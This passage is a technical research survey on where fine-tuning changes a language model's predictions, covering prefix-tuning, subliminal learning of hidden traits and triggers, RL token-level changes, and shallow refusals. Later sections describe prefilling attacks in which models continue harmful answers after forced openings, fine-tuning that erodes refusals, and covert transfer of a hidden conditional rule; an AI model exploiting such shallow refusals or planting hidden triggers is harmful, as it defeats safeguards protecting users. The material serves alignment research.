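In both explanations, training has only a weak effect on later predictions. They also overlap mathematically, because predictable text carries little harm information. If a model gives one token a probability of 99%, harm information at that point can't exceed 0.01, since the model so rarely writes anything else.

When "request" and "question" would work equally well in a refusal, SFT still pushes the model towards the word used in the example, while reward training doesn't consistently push it towards either. Reward training should therefore change fewer late tokens than SFT in text the model itself would write, apart from side effects of shared weights.

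SFT and reward training with a KL penalty should also respond differently to longer training. Once the model has learned the opening, SFT should change predictions further into the response. The KL penalty makes it best to leave later predictions unchanged if they don't affect the reward, however long training continues.

The explanations are hard to tell apart for DPO. It trains on fixed responses, so the argument from predictability applies, and the autoregressive consistency theorem covers both DPO and SFT. But its loss is also derived from the objective Young studies, reward minus a KL penalty. Shao and colleagues found that three models diverged most from their DPO-trained versions at early tokens, but also that the probability of later tokens rose to as much as 0.9. Either explanation could account for these results.

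A better experiment would vary which part of the response determines the reward. One could train two copies of a model on their own responses, rewarding one for how the answer begins and the other for whether the last sentence contains a safety warning. Both copies start with equally predictable text, but the reward is determined early in the response for one and late for the other. If harm information, or its equivalent for other rewards, determines where training acts, the second copy should change mainly near the end. Young's proposed remedy, a penalty for failing to return to a refusal after harmful text, relies on the same principle.

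## Does a fine-tuned model behave like the original model with a hidden prefix?

The explanations so far cover where in a response training acts, but not what the changed weights do when the model runs. Fine-tuning may work much like an invisible system prompt, so that the tuned model behaves as the original would if extra text or vectors came before the conversation.

The hidden-prefix idea describes fine-tuning on a single narrow subject or style fairly well, and fine-tuning that teaches new skills less well. The evidence is mixed for the broad training that turns a base model into an assistant.

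### What the hypothesis claims

In its exact form, the hypothesis is that there is one fixed prefix $s$ such that, for every prompt $x$, response $y$, position $t$ and next token $v$,

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \approx \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid s, x, y_{<t})$$

The prefix can be ordinary text or trained vectors. It must be the same for every prompt, since otherwise it could contain the answer. It must also be much smaller than the training data, or it could contain all the examples.

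To confirm the hypothesis, one would train the prefix $s$ until the base model matched the tuned model on some prompts, then measure the per-position KL divergence between the two on unfamiliar prompts and late in long answers. If the hypothesis is right, the divergence should stay close to zero. A tuned behaviour that no prefix can produce would refute the hypothesis. Failing to find a suitable prefix is weaker evidence against it, because the search may have been poor. The URIAL prompt was in effect an attempt to write $s$ by hand, and it fell short on newer models.

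Two models with matching outputs could still work differently inside. A stronger, mechanistic version of the hypothesis is that the changed weights matter mainly while the model processes the tokens before its response, and that later tokens pick up the change through attention. Researchers can test this by switching an adapter off at chosen tokens.

A hidden prefix doesn't necessarily cause shallow adaptation. The prefix "Reply in French" would mainly change the first word, because a base model that has started in French continues in French even without the prefix. But the prefix "End every answer with a proverb" would change the last sentence most.

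Changing a model's weights can exactly reproduce the effect of a prompt, but this doesn't mean that a prompt can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that adding a context has exactly the same effect as a particular small update to the weights of a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to newer model designs. In its experiments, Google's Gemma 3 with patched weights and no context wrote the same tokens as the original model with the context. However, the update depends on the token the model is processing, whereas fine-tuning makes one permanent change. Most weight changes may also have no equivalent prompt.

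### What a learned prefix can do

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced training a prefix at every layer. The method reserves a few positions before the input, typically ten for short outputs, and stores trainable vectors there for each layer. Training uses the ordinary SFT loss but updates only these vectors.

They compared this with full fine-tuning on two kinds of task, describing data tables with GPT-2 and summarising news with another model, BART. BLEU and ROUGE-L both measure overlap with text written by people:

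| Task | Measure | Full fine-tuning | Learned prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions | BLEU | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| WebNLG, topics seen in training | BLEU | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| WebNLG, unseen topics | BLEU | 27.7 | 45.6 |
| News summaries | ROUGE-L | 37.25 | 36.05 |

The prefix did nearly as well as full fine-tuning on familiar material, and much better on unseen topics. With a larger GPT-2, the gap on unseen topics was smaller, with the prefix scoring 47.7 and full fine-tuning 43.1. Small trainable layers inserted into the frozen network did about as well as the prefix on unseen topics, so the advantage probably comes from keeping the original weights unchanged.

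Li and Liang also tried training vectors only at the bottom layer, which is like inventing ten ideal words. This gave a BLEU score of 62.2 on the restaurant task, against 69.7 for the full prefix. Real words are more restricted than trained vectors, so Li and Liang treat this score as an upper limit on what a text prompt could achieve. A fine-tuned model could therefore behave like the original with a hidden prefix even if no real words match that prefix.

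These results show that a prefix can often have the same effect as fine-tuning, but not that the two work in the same way.

### What a prefix has trouble teaching

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix can change. Within one attention layer, let $o_i$ be the original output at token $i$. Adding a one-vector prefix changes it to

$$o_i' = \lambda_i\,\mu + (1 - \lambda_i)\,o_i$$

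where $\lambda_i$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to the prefix. The vector $\mu$ comes from the prefix alone, so it is the same for every token and every prompt. The prefix thus pulls all the outputs towards one fixed point. As noted earlier, it can't change how the remaining attention divides among the ordinary tokens, whereas full fine-tuning can.

In one experiment, a one-layer model trained to sort digits in ascending order did so correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. A one-vector prefix achieved 0%, because the model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

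A prefix works much better when the model already has the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on four tasks without indicating which one to perform, so it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for any one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

Prefixes can also combine skills. A 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, which included sorting and adding one, reached 93% with a ten-vector prefix when the new task was to sort the digits and then add one to each. It reached only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it appears, which needs a different skill. Petrov and colleagues report that fine-tuning the same number of parameters elsewhere in a model can be enough to learn a new task, so the small size of a prefix doesn't fully explain the failure.

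These models had very few skills to combine. Large language models have far more, so the distinction between combining old skills and learning a new one is much less clear for them.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* gives a simpler example of the same kind of limit. A model learns to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything, with all values equally likely. Putting a series of flips before the input can only make it predict as if the bias lies around a single value. No series can make it predict as if the coin is one of two particular coins, such as one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. Trained vectors improved predictions in the experiments but didn't overcome this limit. Changing the weights can overcome it, because that alters how the model updates its predictions as it sees more flips.

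Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute part of Petrov's explanation. They find that in large models, which have many layers, prefixes do change attention patterns substantially. Prefix-tuning still did worse than LoRA on the three benchmarks where they compared the two directly. They attribute this to the prefix and the input competing for attention, so that if either is long, it can leave too little for the other.

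If every token and prefix vector received equal attention, a ten-vector prefix would get half of the attention after ten tokens of text, but only about 1% after 1,000. Trained prefixes can attract more than an equal share, but they still compete with the text for attention. Changed weights don't, because the model applies them at every token. A tuned model whose behaviour persisted through very long contexts, where the effect of every trained prefix had faded, would be a good counterexample to the hypothesis.

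### Adapters that work only on the prompt

*PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of fine-tuning's effect can come from changing only how the model processes the prompt. It trained adapters that are active while the model reads the prompt and then switch off. The original weights process every token that the model generates, although those tokens still attend to the altered representations of the prompt.

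The method was meant to save computation when a server runs hundreds of adapters at once, but it is also a useful experiment. The model predicts its first output token while processing the last prompt token, so the adapter acts on that prediction directly. The adapter can influence later predictions only through attention to the prompt and through the text already written.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues used LoRA and DiReFT, which edits the vectors passed between layers instead of the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, adapters applied only to the prompt had a higher loss on held-out data than adapters applied to every token. Raising the adapter's rank reduced the loss.

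The differences on benchmarks were smaller. The scores below are for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the adapter types and ranks that they tried:

| Training and test | No adapter | Prompt only | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions, three benchmarks | 13.9 | 48.7 | 50.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 24.8 | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, competition mathematics (MATH) | 17.1 | 13.8 | 16.2 |
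| Reinforcement learning, coding (HumanEval) | 37.2 | 39.9 | 38.8 |

In the first two rows, prompt-only adapters achieved about 95% of the gain from ordinary ones. The other two rows provide little evidence about the hypothesis, because neither kind of adapter improved the average MATH score, and the HumanEval scores for ordinary adapters ranged from 25.6 to 51.2 depending on type and rank.

For SFT, the overall difference between prompt-only and ordinary adapters across two model sizes wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.083). But with the 8-billion-weight model, the ordinary adapter did better in seven of eight comparisons, so the prompt-only adapter is probably slightly worse. For reinforcement learning, the prompt-only adapters were 2.04 points worse on average across both models tested, which was significant (p = 0.014). The gap was largest on GSM8K, and Lanpouthakoun and colleagues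 couldn't explain why.

SFT loss depends on the exact wording of a response, while benchmarks mostly check the final answer or whether the response follows an instruction. An adapter that stays on during the response may mainly improve the wording, which would explain why the loss differs more clearly than the benchmark scores.

A prompt-only adapter can influence a response thousands of tokens after the prompt ends, but this depends on the kind of adapter. The researchers expected the effect to fade as the response grew longer, so they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write texts of a requested length, some over ten thousand tokens. With prompt-only LoRA, the effect didn't fade, and the model followed the requested lengths about as well as with ordinary LoRA throughout. The model trained with prompt-only DiReFT stopped adjusting to the requested length and tended to write far too much, often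 until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

This is good evidence that processing the prompt differently can produce most of the benefit of fine-tuning on some tasks. It isn't evidence for a fixed prefix, because the adapter can change how the model processes each prompt in a different way, for instance by helping it work out part of a mathematics problem while reading it. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues also trained these adapters under the restriction from the start. An ordinary adapter, which doesn't have that restriction, may make more use of the later tokens.

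### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

If fine-tuning acts like a fixed prefix, it should change the model's internal state in a similar way whatever the text is about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found such a change in models fine-tuned on narrow subjects (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

They gave each model and its fine-tuned version the same 10,000 pieces of web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation (the vector that layer computes at that token) from the tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the texts. These tokens were part of the input, so the result doesn't concern the opening of a response.

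Next they translated the average differences into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also added the differences to the tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, a technique called steering. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began a document about a cake-baking method. Steering generally produced text similar to the training data in format and subject.

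To check that they weren't reading too much into the words, Minder and colleagues gave the activation results to an AI agent and had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it had the activation results and could ask the models five questions. An agent that could ask fifty questions but had no activation results identified it in 39%.

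Adding a constant vector at every token is very close to what a one-vector prefix does in Petrov's formula, except that attention scales the prefix's vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw general conclusions from hints scattered through their training data. They too found that in many cases LoRA had essentially learned to add one constant vector, and training such a vector from scratch produced the same generalisation.

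The change doesn't seem specific to the first few input tokens. Minder and colleagues found that, across the first 128 positions, later ones generally carried less information about the fine-tuning but still carried some. In a follow-up discussion, Minder compared the direction of the average difference across 256 positions in one model. The direction was distinct at the first token and nearly constant after that. He suggested this is because the first token works as an "attention sink", a token that attracts a lot of attention whatever it is.

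Minder also said that adding the differences to the original model made it write scientific-sounding documents about baking cakes, but without the false facts. A constant shift seems able to reproduce the subject and style of the training data, while the specific facts depend on other changes to the weights.

Minder and colleagues argue that learning this shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along the shift with the original model's values. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two of them, so the shift had been making those two models worse at predicting unrelated text.

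They also mixed unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts greatly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. The models also generally learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama-3.2-1B, so part of the weaker trace may reflect weaker learning.

Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace of this kind. That makes sense if the shift comes from what the training examples share, because chat examples cover many subjects. It also means a constant shift is a poor model of how a chatbot learns to refuse, since refusal training has to make the model treat harmful and harmless requests differently.

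### Subliminal learning and the leading context

The most direct evidence for the mechanistic version of the hypothesis comes from subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, writes lists of random numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists sometimes starts to prefer cats, even though the lists never mention them. The effect normally occurs only if the two models start from the same weights.

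Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter. In their main experiments with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, it was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles.

The effect depended even more on the leading context. Nief and colleagues trained students with one system prompt and tested them with others. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, and the ChatGPT version tells it that it is ChatGPT. The table gives the share of answers that named the wolf when the teacher loved wolves, using the rank that worked best for each matching pair:

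| Training prompt | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rank 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty, rank 8 | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT, rank 8 | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt almost always chose the wolf when it saw that prompt again, and almost never when it saw the Qwen prompt. The ChatGPT prompt itself seems to make the wolf a more likely answer, which would explain the 18 to 20% in the last column for the other two students. That rate probably isn't transfer, since it hardly depends on how they were trained.

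Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. The student still showed most of the effect when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little of it when the adapter was active everywhere except at that word. When the system prompt was empty, the same was true of the formatting tokens that mark the start of each chat turn.

They traced the signal further by copying activations from a student that had the preference into the original model, which had no adapter and used a different system prompt. This recreated the preference when the activations went into any of several places in the context, but not when they went into the last token before the response. The signal apparently has to be earlier, where later tokens can reach it through attention.

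The adapter acts almost like a literal hidden prefix. It changes what the model computes at a few familiar tokens in the leading context, and those changes affect the rest of the conversation. Unlike an added prefix, however, it depends on those tokens being present, and removing them largely removes the behaviour.

It is less clear how general this is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a single steering vector is largely necessary and sufficient for the effect, even with other LoRA settings and with code instead of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found this only for some students. When they gave the teacher its preference by adding a vector to its activations, the student learned to imitate it at the same layer. When they used a system prompt instead, the student picked up the preference about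 as strongly but showed no matching vector at any layer.

Hadley and Gultepe averaged the student's activation changes over the tokens of its responses. If the important changes were at a few tokens in the leading context, as in Nief and colleagues' experiments, this average could have missed them. But that may not fully explain the disagreement, because Hadley and Gultepe got nearly complete transfer with Llama-3.1-8B, while Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning with Llama 3.1.

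### Skills that simple prompts and vectors don't reproduce

A prompt can easily make a model prefer wolves, so this preference is a weak test of the hypothesis. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested subliminal learning with skills that are much harder to put into a prompt.

The researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that no language model could have seen before. They trained the student only on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after removing anything containing digits. The student's predictions still explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for the best linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities. Training on the sampled text alone taught it the answer format but not the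 function.

Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that matched the student. They also trained a steering vector directly on the task and added it at one layer. The vector explained 39% of the variation on familiar kinds of input, about the same as the student. On inputs outside the training range, it explained only 11%, compared with 29% for the student. On counting letters in a list of words, the best vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, while the student reached 59.8%.

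Testing on unfamiliar inputs matters because a prefix could match a tuned model on the training task through a different mechanism that works on a narrower range of inputs. If Dubiński and colleagues had tested only familiar inputs, the vector would have seemed to explain everything the student had learned about the random network.

They also transferred a hidden rule. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name, and a student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names. A rule like this is compatible with a fixed prefix, because a system prompt can state a condition. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that adding one constant vector reproduced a hidden trigger in one of their tasks, because the rest of the network can respond to the vector differently in different contexts.

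The results for skills are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, but they are mainly evidence against its simplest forms. A single vector at one layer is much weaker than Li and Liang's trained prefixes, which have many vectors at every layer. A fairer test would be to train a full prefix to imitate the student and then compare the two on the unfamiliar inputs.

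## When does fine-tuning change later tokens as well?

Preferences are easier than skills to reproduce with a hidden prefix, and training them may also be easier to confine to the first tokens. When reinforcement learning teaches a model competition mathematics, its predictions change at scattered points throughout the solution, and much of the gain in accuracy can depend on the later changes. SFT on long worked solutions changes later tokens even more widely. In both cases, the average change is still largest near the start, but later changes also matter.

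### Scattered changes under reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical* has the most detailed measurements. It compares Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One used DAPO, which has no penalty for drifting from the base model and lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise more. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints. The trained models wrote 32 answers to each AIME problem, and Meng and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model at every token.

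The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL. In a 3,000-token answer, that still leaves up to about 500 tokens where the DAPO model could diverge more.

These figures use truncated distributions, which can hide changes. If the base model gives a token 71% probability and the trained model gives it 99%, cutting both distributions off at 70% leaves only that token in each, so the measured divergence is zero. However, when the researchers repeated the calculation with full distributions on AIME 2025, the great majority of positions still showed almost no change.

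Meng and colleagues attribute the early peak in average divergence to the choice of approach, and the small rise at the end to answer formatting and the decision to stop. They measure position as a fraction of the response's length, so the first 1% of a 3,000-token answer is 30 tokens. Individual answers look quite different from the average, with large changes scattered throughout. The same broad pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

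Most of these changes promote a token that was already likely under the base model. Where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model.

Other training methods can have different effects. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a variant of RLVR that promotes tokens with a base probability below 0.1% to first choice more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with.

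### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the scattered changes matter by having one model write the answer but letting the other choose the token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set threshold. After a fixed number of swaps, the first model finished alone. The table shows the average number of swaps per answer it took to gain or lose roughly all of the benefit of RLVR, not counting cases where both models picked the same token.

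| Test and training method | Base model given RL tokens | Tokens swapped | RL model given base tokens | Tokens swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2% to over 25% | 38 (3.9%) | 25.5% to under 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8.2% to over 44% | 280 (7.8%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3% to over 14% | 13 (1.5%) | 12.7% to under 4% | 31 (4.7%) |
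| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5% to over 33% | 230 (6.5%) | 32% to under 4.5% | 181 (9.9%) |

Taking the RL model's token wherever the two models clearly disagree is close to just running the RL model, so recovering the full gain this way is less surprising than it looks. Limiting the number of swaps is more informative. The procedure makes its swaps in order from the start of the answer, so if the opening decided everything, accuracy would jump after the first few swaps and then level off. The first few did help measurably, but accuracy kept rising as the researchers allowed more.

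*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that replacing the base model's token with the RL model's wherever the two disagreed, at 1.0 to 4.1% of tokens, reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly. This is guaranteed if both models always pick their most likely token, because the corrected text is then identical to the RL model's. As a control, tokens were replaced with random alternatives from the base model's top 20. This did no better than leaving the base model's output unchanged, and often did worse, so the gain depends on which tokens are substituted.

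The effect of changing later tokens also depends on where the changes occur. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the RL model often wrote "Wait" where the base model would have written "So" or a section heading. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" whenever it was among its five most likely tokens lowered accuracy on 120 AIME problems to 6.25%. All 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer. The RL model has apparently learned when to reconsider, which is hard to reproduce by inserting a word according to a fixed rule.

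Meng and colleagues conclude that RLVR steers the base model towards solutions it could already reach. Their token swaps don't fully establish this, because the inserted tokens may carry some of the RL model's problem-solving ability. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that a base model with 0.6 billion weights recovered most of the reasoning performance of an 8-billion-weight model when the larger model intervened on about 8% of the tokens. The small model also outperformed its own fine-tuned version, so some of that ability presumably came from the larger model.

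*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) provides the best evidence that fine-tuning mainly changes the first tokens. On MATH-500, base and RL models diverged most at the first two tokens, and forcing the base model to begin with a suitable cue recovered most of RL's gain. Editing the weights to make the cue more likely worked about as well.

Problem difficulty may explain the disagreement. MATH-500 is easier than AIME, and a shorter, easier solution has fewer points where the model can go wrong after a good start. Running both experiments with the same models on easy and hard problems would test this.

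### SFT changes more of the response

Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples of reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The divergence again peaked near the start, but it was elevated across the whole response, and many more positions changed than under DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning also more often promoted tokens that the base model had given low probability.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B's base model in two ways on the same mathematics questions. In SFT, the model learned to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers.

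On MATH-500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for an SFT model and 0.084 for the RL model. The tokens these models chose had moved an average of 10.6 places in the ranking after SFT and 0.98 after RL. SFT produced large shifts throughout the response, while the RL model's shifts occurred at only a few positions.

On one algebra puzzle, SFT shifted 390 tokens and RL shifted 15. These counts exaggerate the difference, because the SFT answer was full of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" and was probably much longer. Length doesn't inflate the average rank shift in the same way, though a few extreme tokens could still raise it.

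The comparison doesn't isolate the training objective either, because SFT used another model's wording while RL used text the model had written itself. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the text's source.

Changes in training loss also show that SFT can affect tokens well past the opening. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* reports that about 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1, equivalent to a probability above 90%, before SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and about 75% did afterwards. That is a net increase of a fifth of all tokens, and because the solutions are thousands of tokens long, nearly all of those tokens must come after the opening.

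Almost half of the tokens in these solutions start with a probability below 90%, so the theorem by Lyu and colleagues, which requires near-certainty, doesn't cover this kind of training.

SFT may also teach something that intervening on a few well-chosen tokens can't reproduce. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), intervening on 5 to 12% of a base model's tokens recovered roughly 76% of the performance gain of RL-trained reasoning models. The same method recovered far less for models that had learned reasoning by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the recovery was meaningful only with the larger base models.

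### How much of the change is restyling?

A change in later tokens could still be stylistic, such as a different way of introducing the final answer. Chen, Perin and colleagues tried to separate stylistic changes from deeper ones in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze the base model's transformer layers and trained only the final linear layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. They trained this layer to match the chat model's next-token distribution at each position.

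This layer can't change how the model combines information from earlier tokens. It can only change which words the model picks given what it has already worked out. Chen and colleagues therefore call whatever the layer can learn "superficial knowledge". They compared the restyled models with the base and chat versions of Llama-2:

| Test and model size | Base | Restyled | Chat | Share of gain from restyling |
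|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |

Chen and colleagues report that restyling produced, on average, 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true and informative. It produced all of the improvement on the toxicity and safety tests.

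One example shows what the restyled model was missing. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added three prices without multiplying by the quantities. The restyled model began "To find the total cost" and worked out the cost of each item correctly, but then added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894. The chat model gave the correct total, \$694, which differs from the restyled model's answer by a single digit near the end of the response.

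The position curves fit this example. The base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, where restyling brought the divergence close to zero. Restyling left more of it at later positions, which suggests that early and late changes differ in kind as well as size. Restyling may also work better on early tokens because chat models open their answers in a few standard ways, which a single layer can learn easily, whereas later text varies much more.

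"Superficial" here describes where the change is in the network. The final layer of Llama-2-7B contains about 131 million numbers, and its input already summarises the whole conversation, so the layer can learn to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. The model passed the safety test completely, so the base model's internal state must already have contained enough information to determine when to refuse.

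By a different measure, the mathematics gain looks superficial too. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures how long a program must be to adapt a pre-trained model to a task. A few kilobytes were enough for strong performance in mathematics, translation and instruction following. Evidently, a change can take very little information to specify and still require more than a new final layer.

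### Does SFT change what a model knows?

Ye, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, studied five Llama models answering short factual questions without access to documents. They sorted the training questions by how often the base model already completed the fact correctly, then fine-tuned the models on different numbers of questions from each group.

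The models were most accurate after fine-tuning on just 240 examples. With 1,920, accuracy was up to 14% lower. Llama-3-8B averaged 45.5% accuracy after training on 1,920 examples it had never completed correctly, compared with 57.5% when the examples were facts it got right between a quarter and half of the time. After training on the unfamiliar examples, it also correctly answered only 83.5% of the facts it had known well, compared with 93.2% after training on well-known facts.

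Much of this damage was reversible. Ye and colleagues took the model trained on unfamiliar facts and reset the 20% of weights that had changed most, which undid over 90% of the total change. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.8%. Apparently the knowledge was still in the model, but unnecessary updates had made it harder to retrieve. Resetting 40% of the weights was riskier, and in one case accuracy fell from 57.7% to 6.9%.

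Ye and colleagues' results provide little evidence about later tokens, because the answers were at most 16 tokens long and the divergence measure covers only the first token. The changes they found are substantive but occur in the opening tokens. If the same fact came up 80 tokens into a biography, the change would presumably appear there instead, but they didn't test this.

The test questions also covered different facts from the training questions, so the results concern existing knowledge, not newly taught facts. A more direct test could use the models that Minder and colleagues trained on false facts about baking. It would compare their predictions with those of the original models on long documents about cakes, to see whether they differ wherever a false fact is about to appear.

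### Which conditions matter?

The best-supported condition for changes to later tokens is that the base model cannot already predict the desired continuation. *Nudging* (2024) compared Llama-2 base and chat models on school mathematics. Where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 10%, the chat model preferred a different token more than 90% of the time. Positions where that probability was below 50% made up 11% of the total but accounted for over 80% of the disagreements.

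This is a correlation, but Qi and colleagues' training on interrupted harmful answers comes close to a causal test. However, Meng and colleagues found that DAPO changed even some tokens the base model had been nearly certain of, while SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated where the base model was unsure.

The training algorithm also affects how concentrated the changes are in the first tokens. In a controlled test, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with two different limits on how much an update could raise a token's probability. The looser limit spread noticeable changes over more positions and reduced the average divergence at the start of the output.

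No experiment here varies only the novelty of the content and measures the effect at later positions. Ye and colleagues varied the familiarity of the facts directly and found that, with larger datasets, less familiar facts produced a larger divergence, but they measured it only at the first token. The comparisons between SFT and RL cover whole responses, but they change the training text and the objective together.

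The effects of length and variety have also not been tested separately. Longer solutions have more places where they can change direction, and the DAPO model needed many more swaps than SimpleRL, but its training was also less constrained. Huang and colleagues varied how uniform the refusals were but did not measure which tokens changed. To test length, one could train models on short and long versions of the same solutions, then compare the models position by position.

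The best evidence on the effect of training length comes from RLVR. Meng and colleagues measured the divergence at successive checkpoints and found that it grew throughout training, fastest at the positions that had changed most. Qwen3-8B was trained for nearly twice as many steps as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its changes were still sparse. Longer RLVR therefore seems to enlarge the changes at a minority of positions more than it spreads changes to other positions.

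There is no comparable evidence on whether longer SFT changes tokens further into the response. Ye and colleagues found that first-token divergence fell as they went from 60 to 240 examples and then rose again, but this doesn't show how divergence changed at later tokens. Plotting divergence by token position at several SFT checkpoints would show whether later tokens change more as training continues.

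## Can refusals be trained to hold beyond the opening?

If a model's refusal depends on its first few words, the model may comply once a response has begun some other way. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can also weaken the refusal, even when the new data is harmless. Researchers have greatly reduced both weaknesses in small models. But the protection works best in situations the training covered, and it sometimes makes the model less accurate or leads it to refuse harmless requests.

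Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2's chat version the opening of a harmful answer and measured how often it continued with harmful content. It did so 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after 40. Newer models can be worse. On a test with longer harmful openings, Bach and colleagues measured rates of 23.0% for Llama-2's chat version, 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96.1% for Qwen-3-8B.

Like SFT, DPO can erode refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that DPO on people's preferences between ordinary chat answers lowered refusal rates on harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for models trained on safety-related text late in pre-training. *Objective Matters* (2026) compares six fine-tuning objectives on the same data and finds similar robustness after a little training but larger differences after more.

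### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' recovery examples each combine a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model learns to give the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, by minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\right]$$

Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the loss never trains the model to write them. In the second term, $x'$ is an ordinary instruction and $y'$ is the answer the model gave before this training. This term discourages changes to the model's other behaviour. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 safety examples.

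This small dataset had a large effect on Llama-2's chat version. The table shows the share of harmful answers:

| Test | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Response starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial prompts found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst of many samples under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

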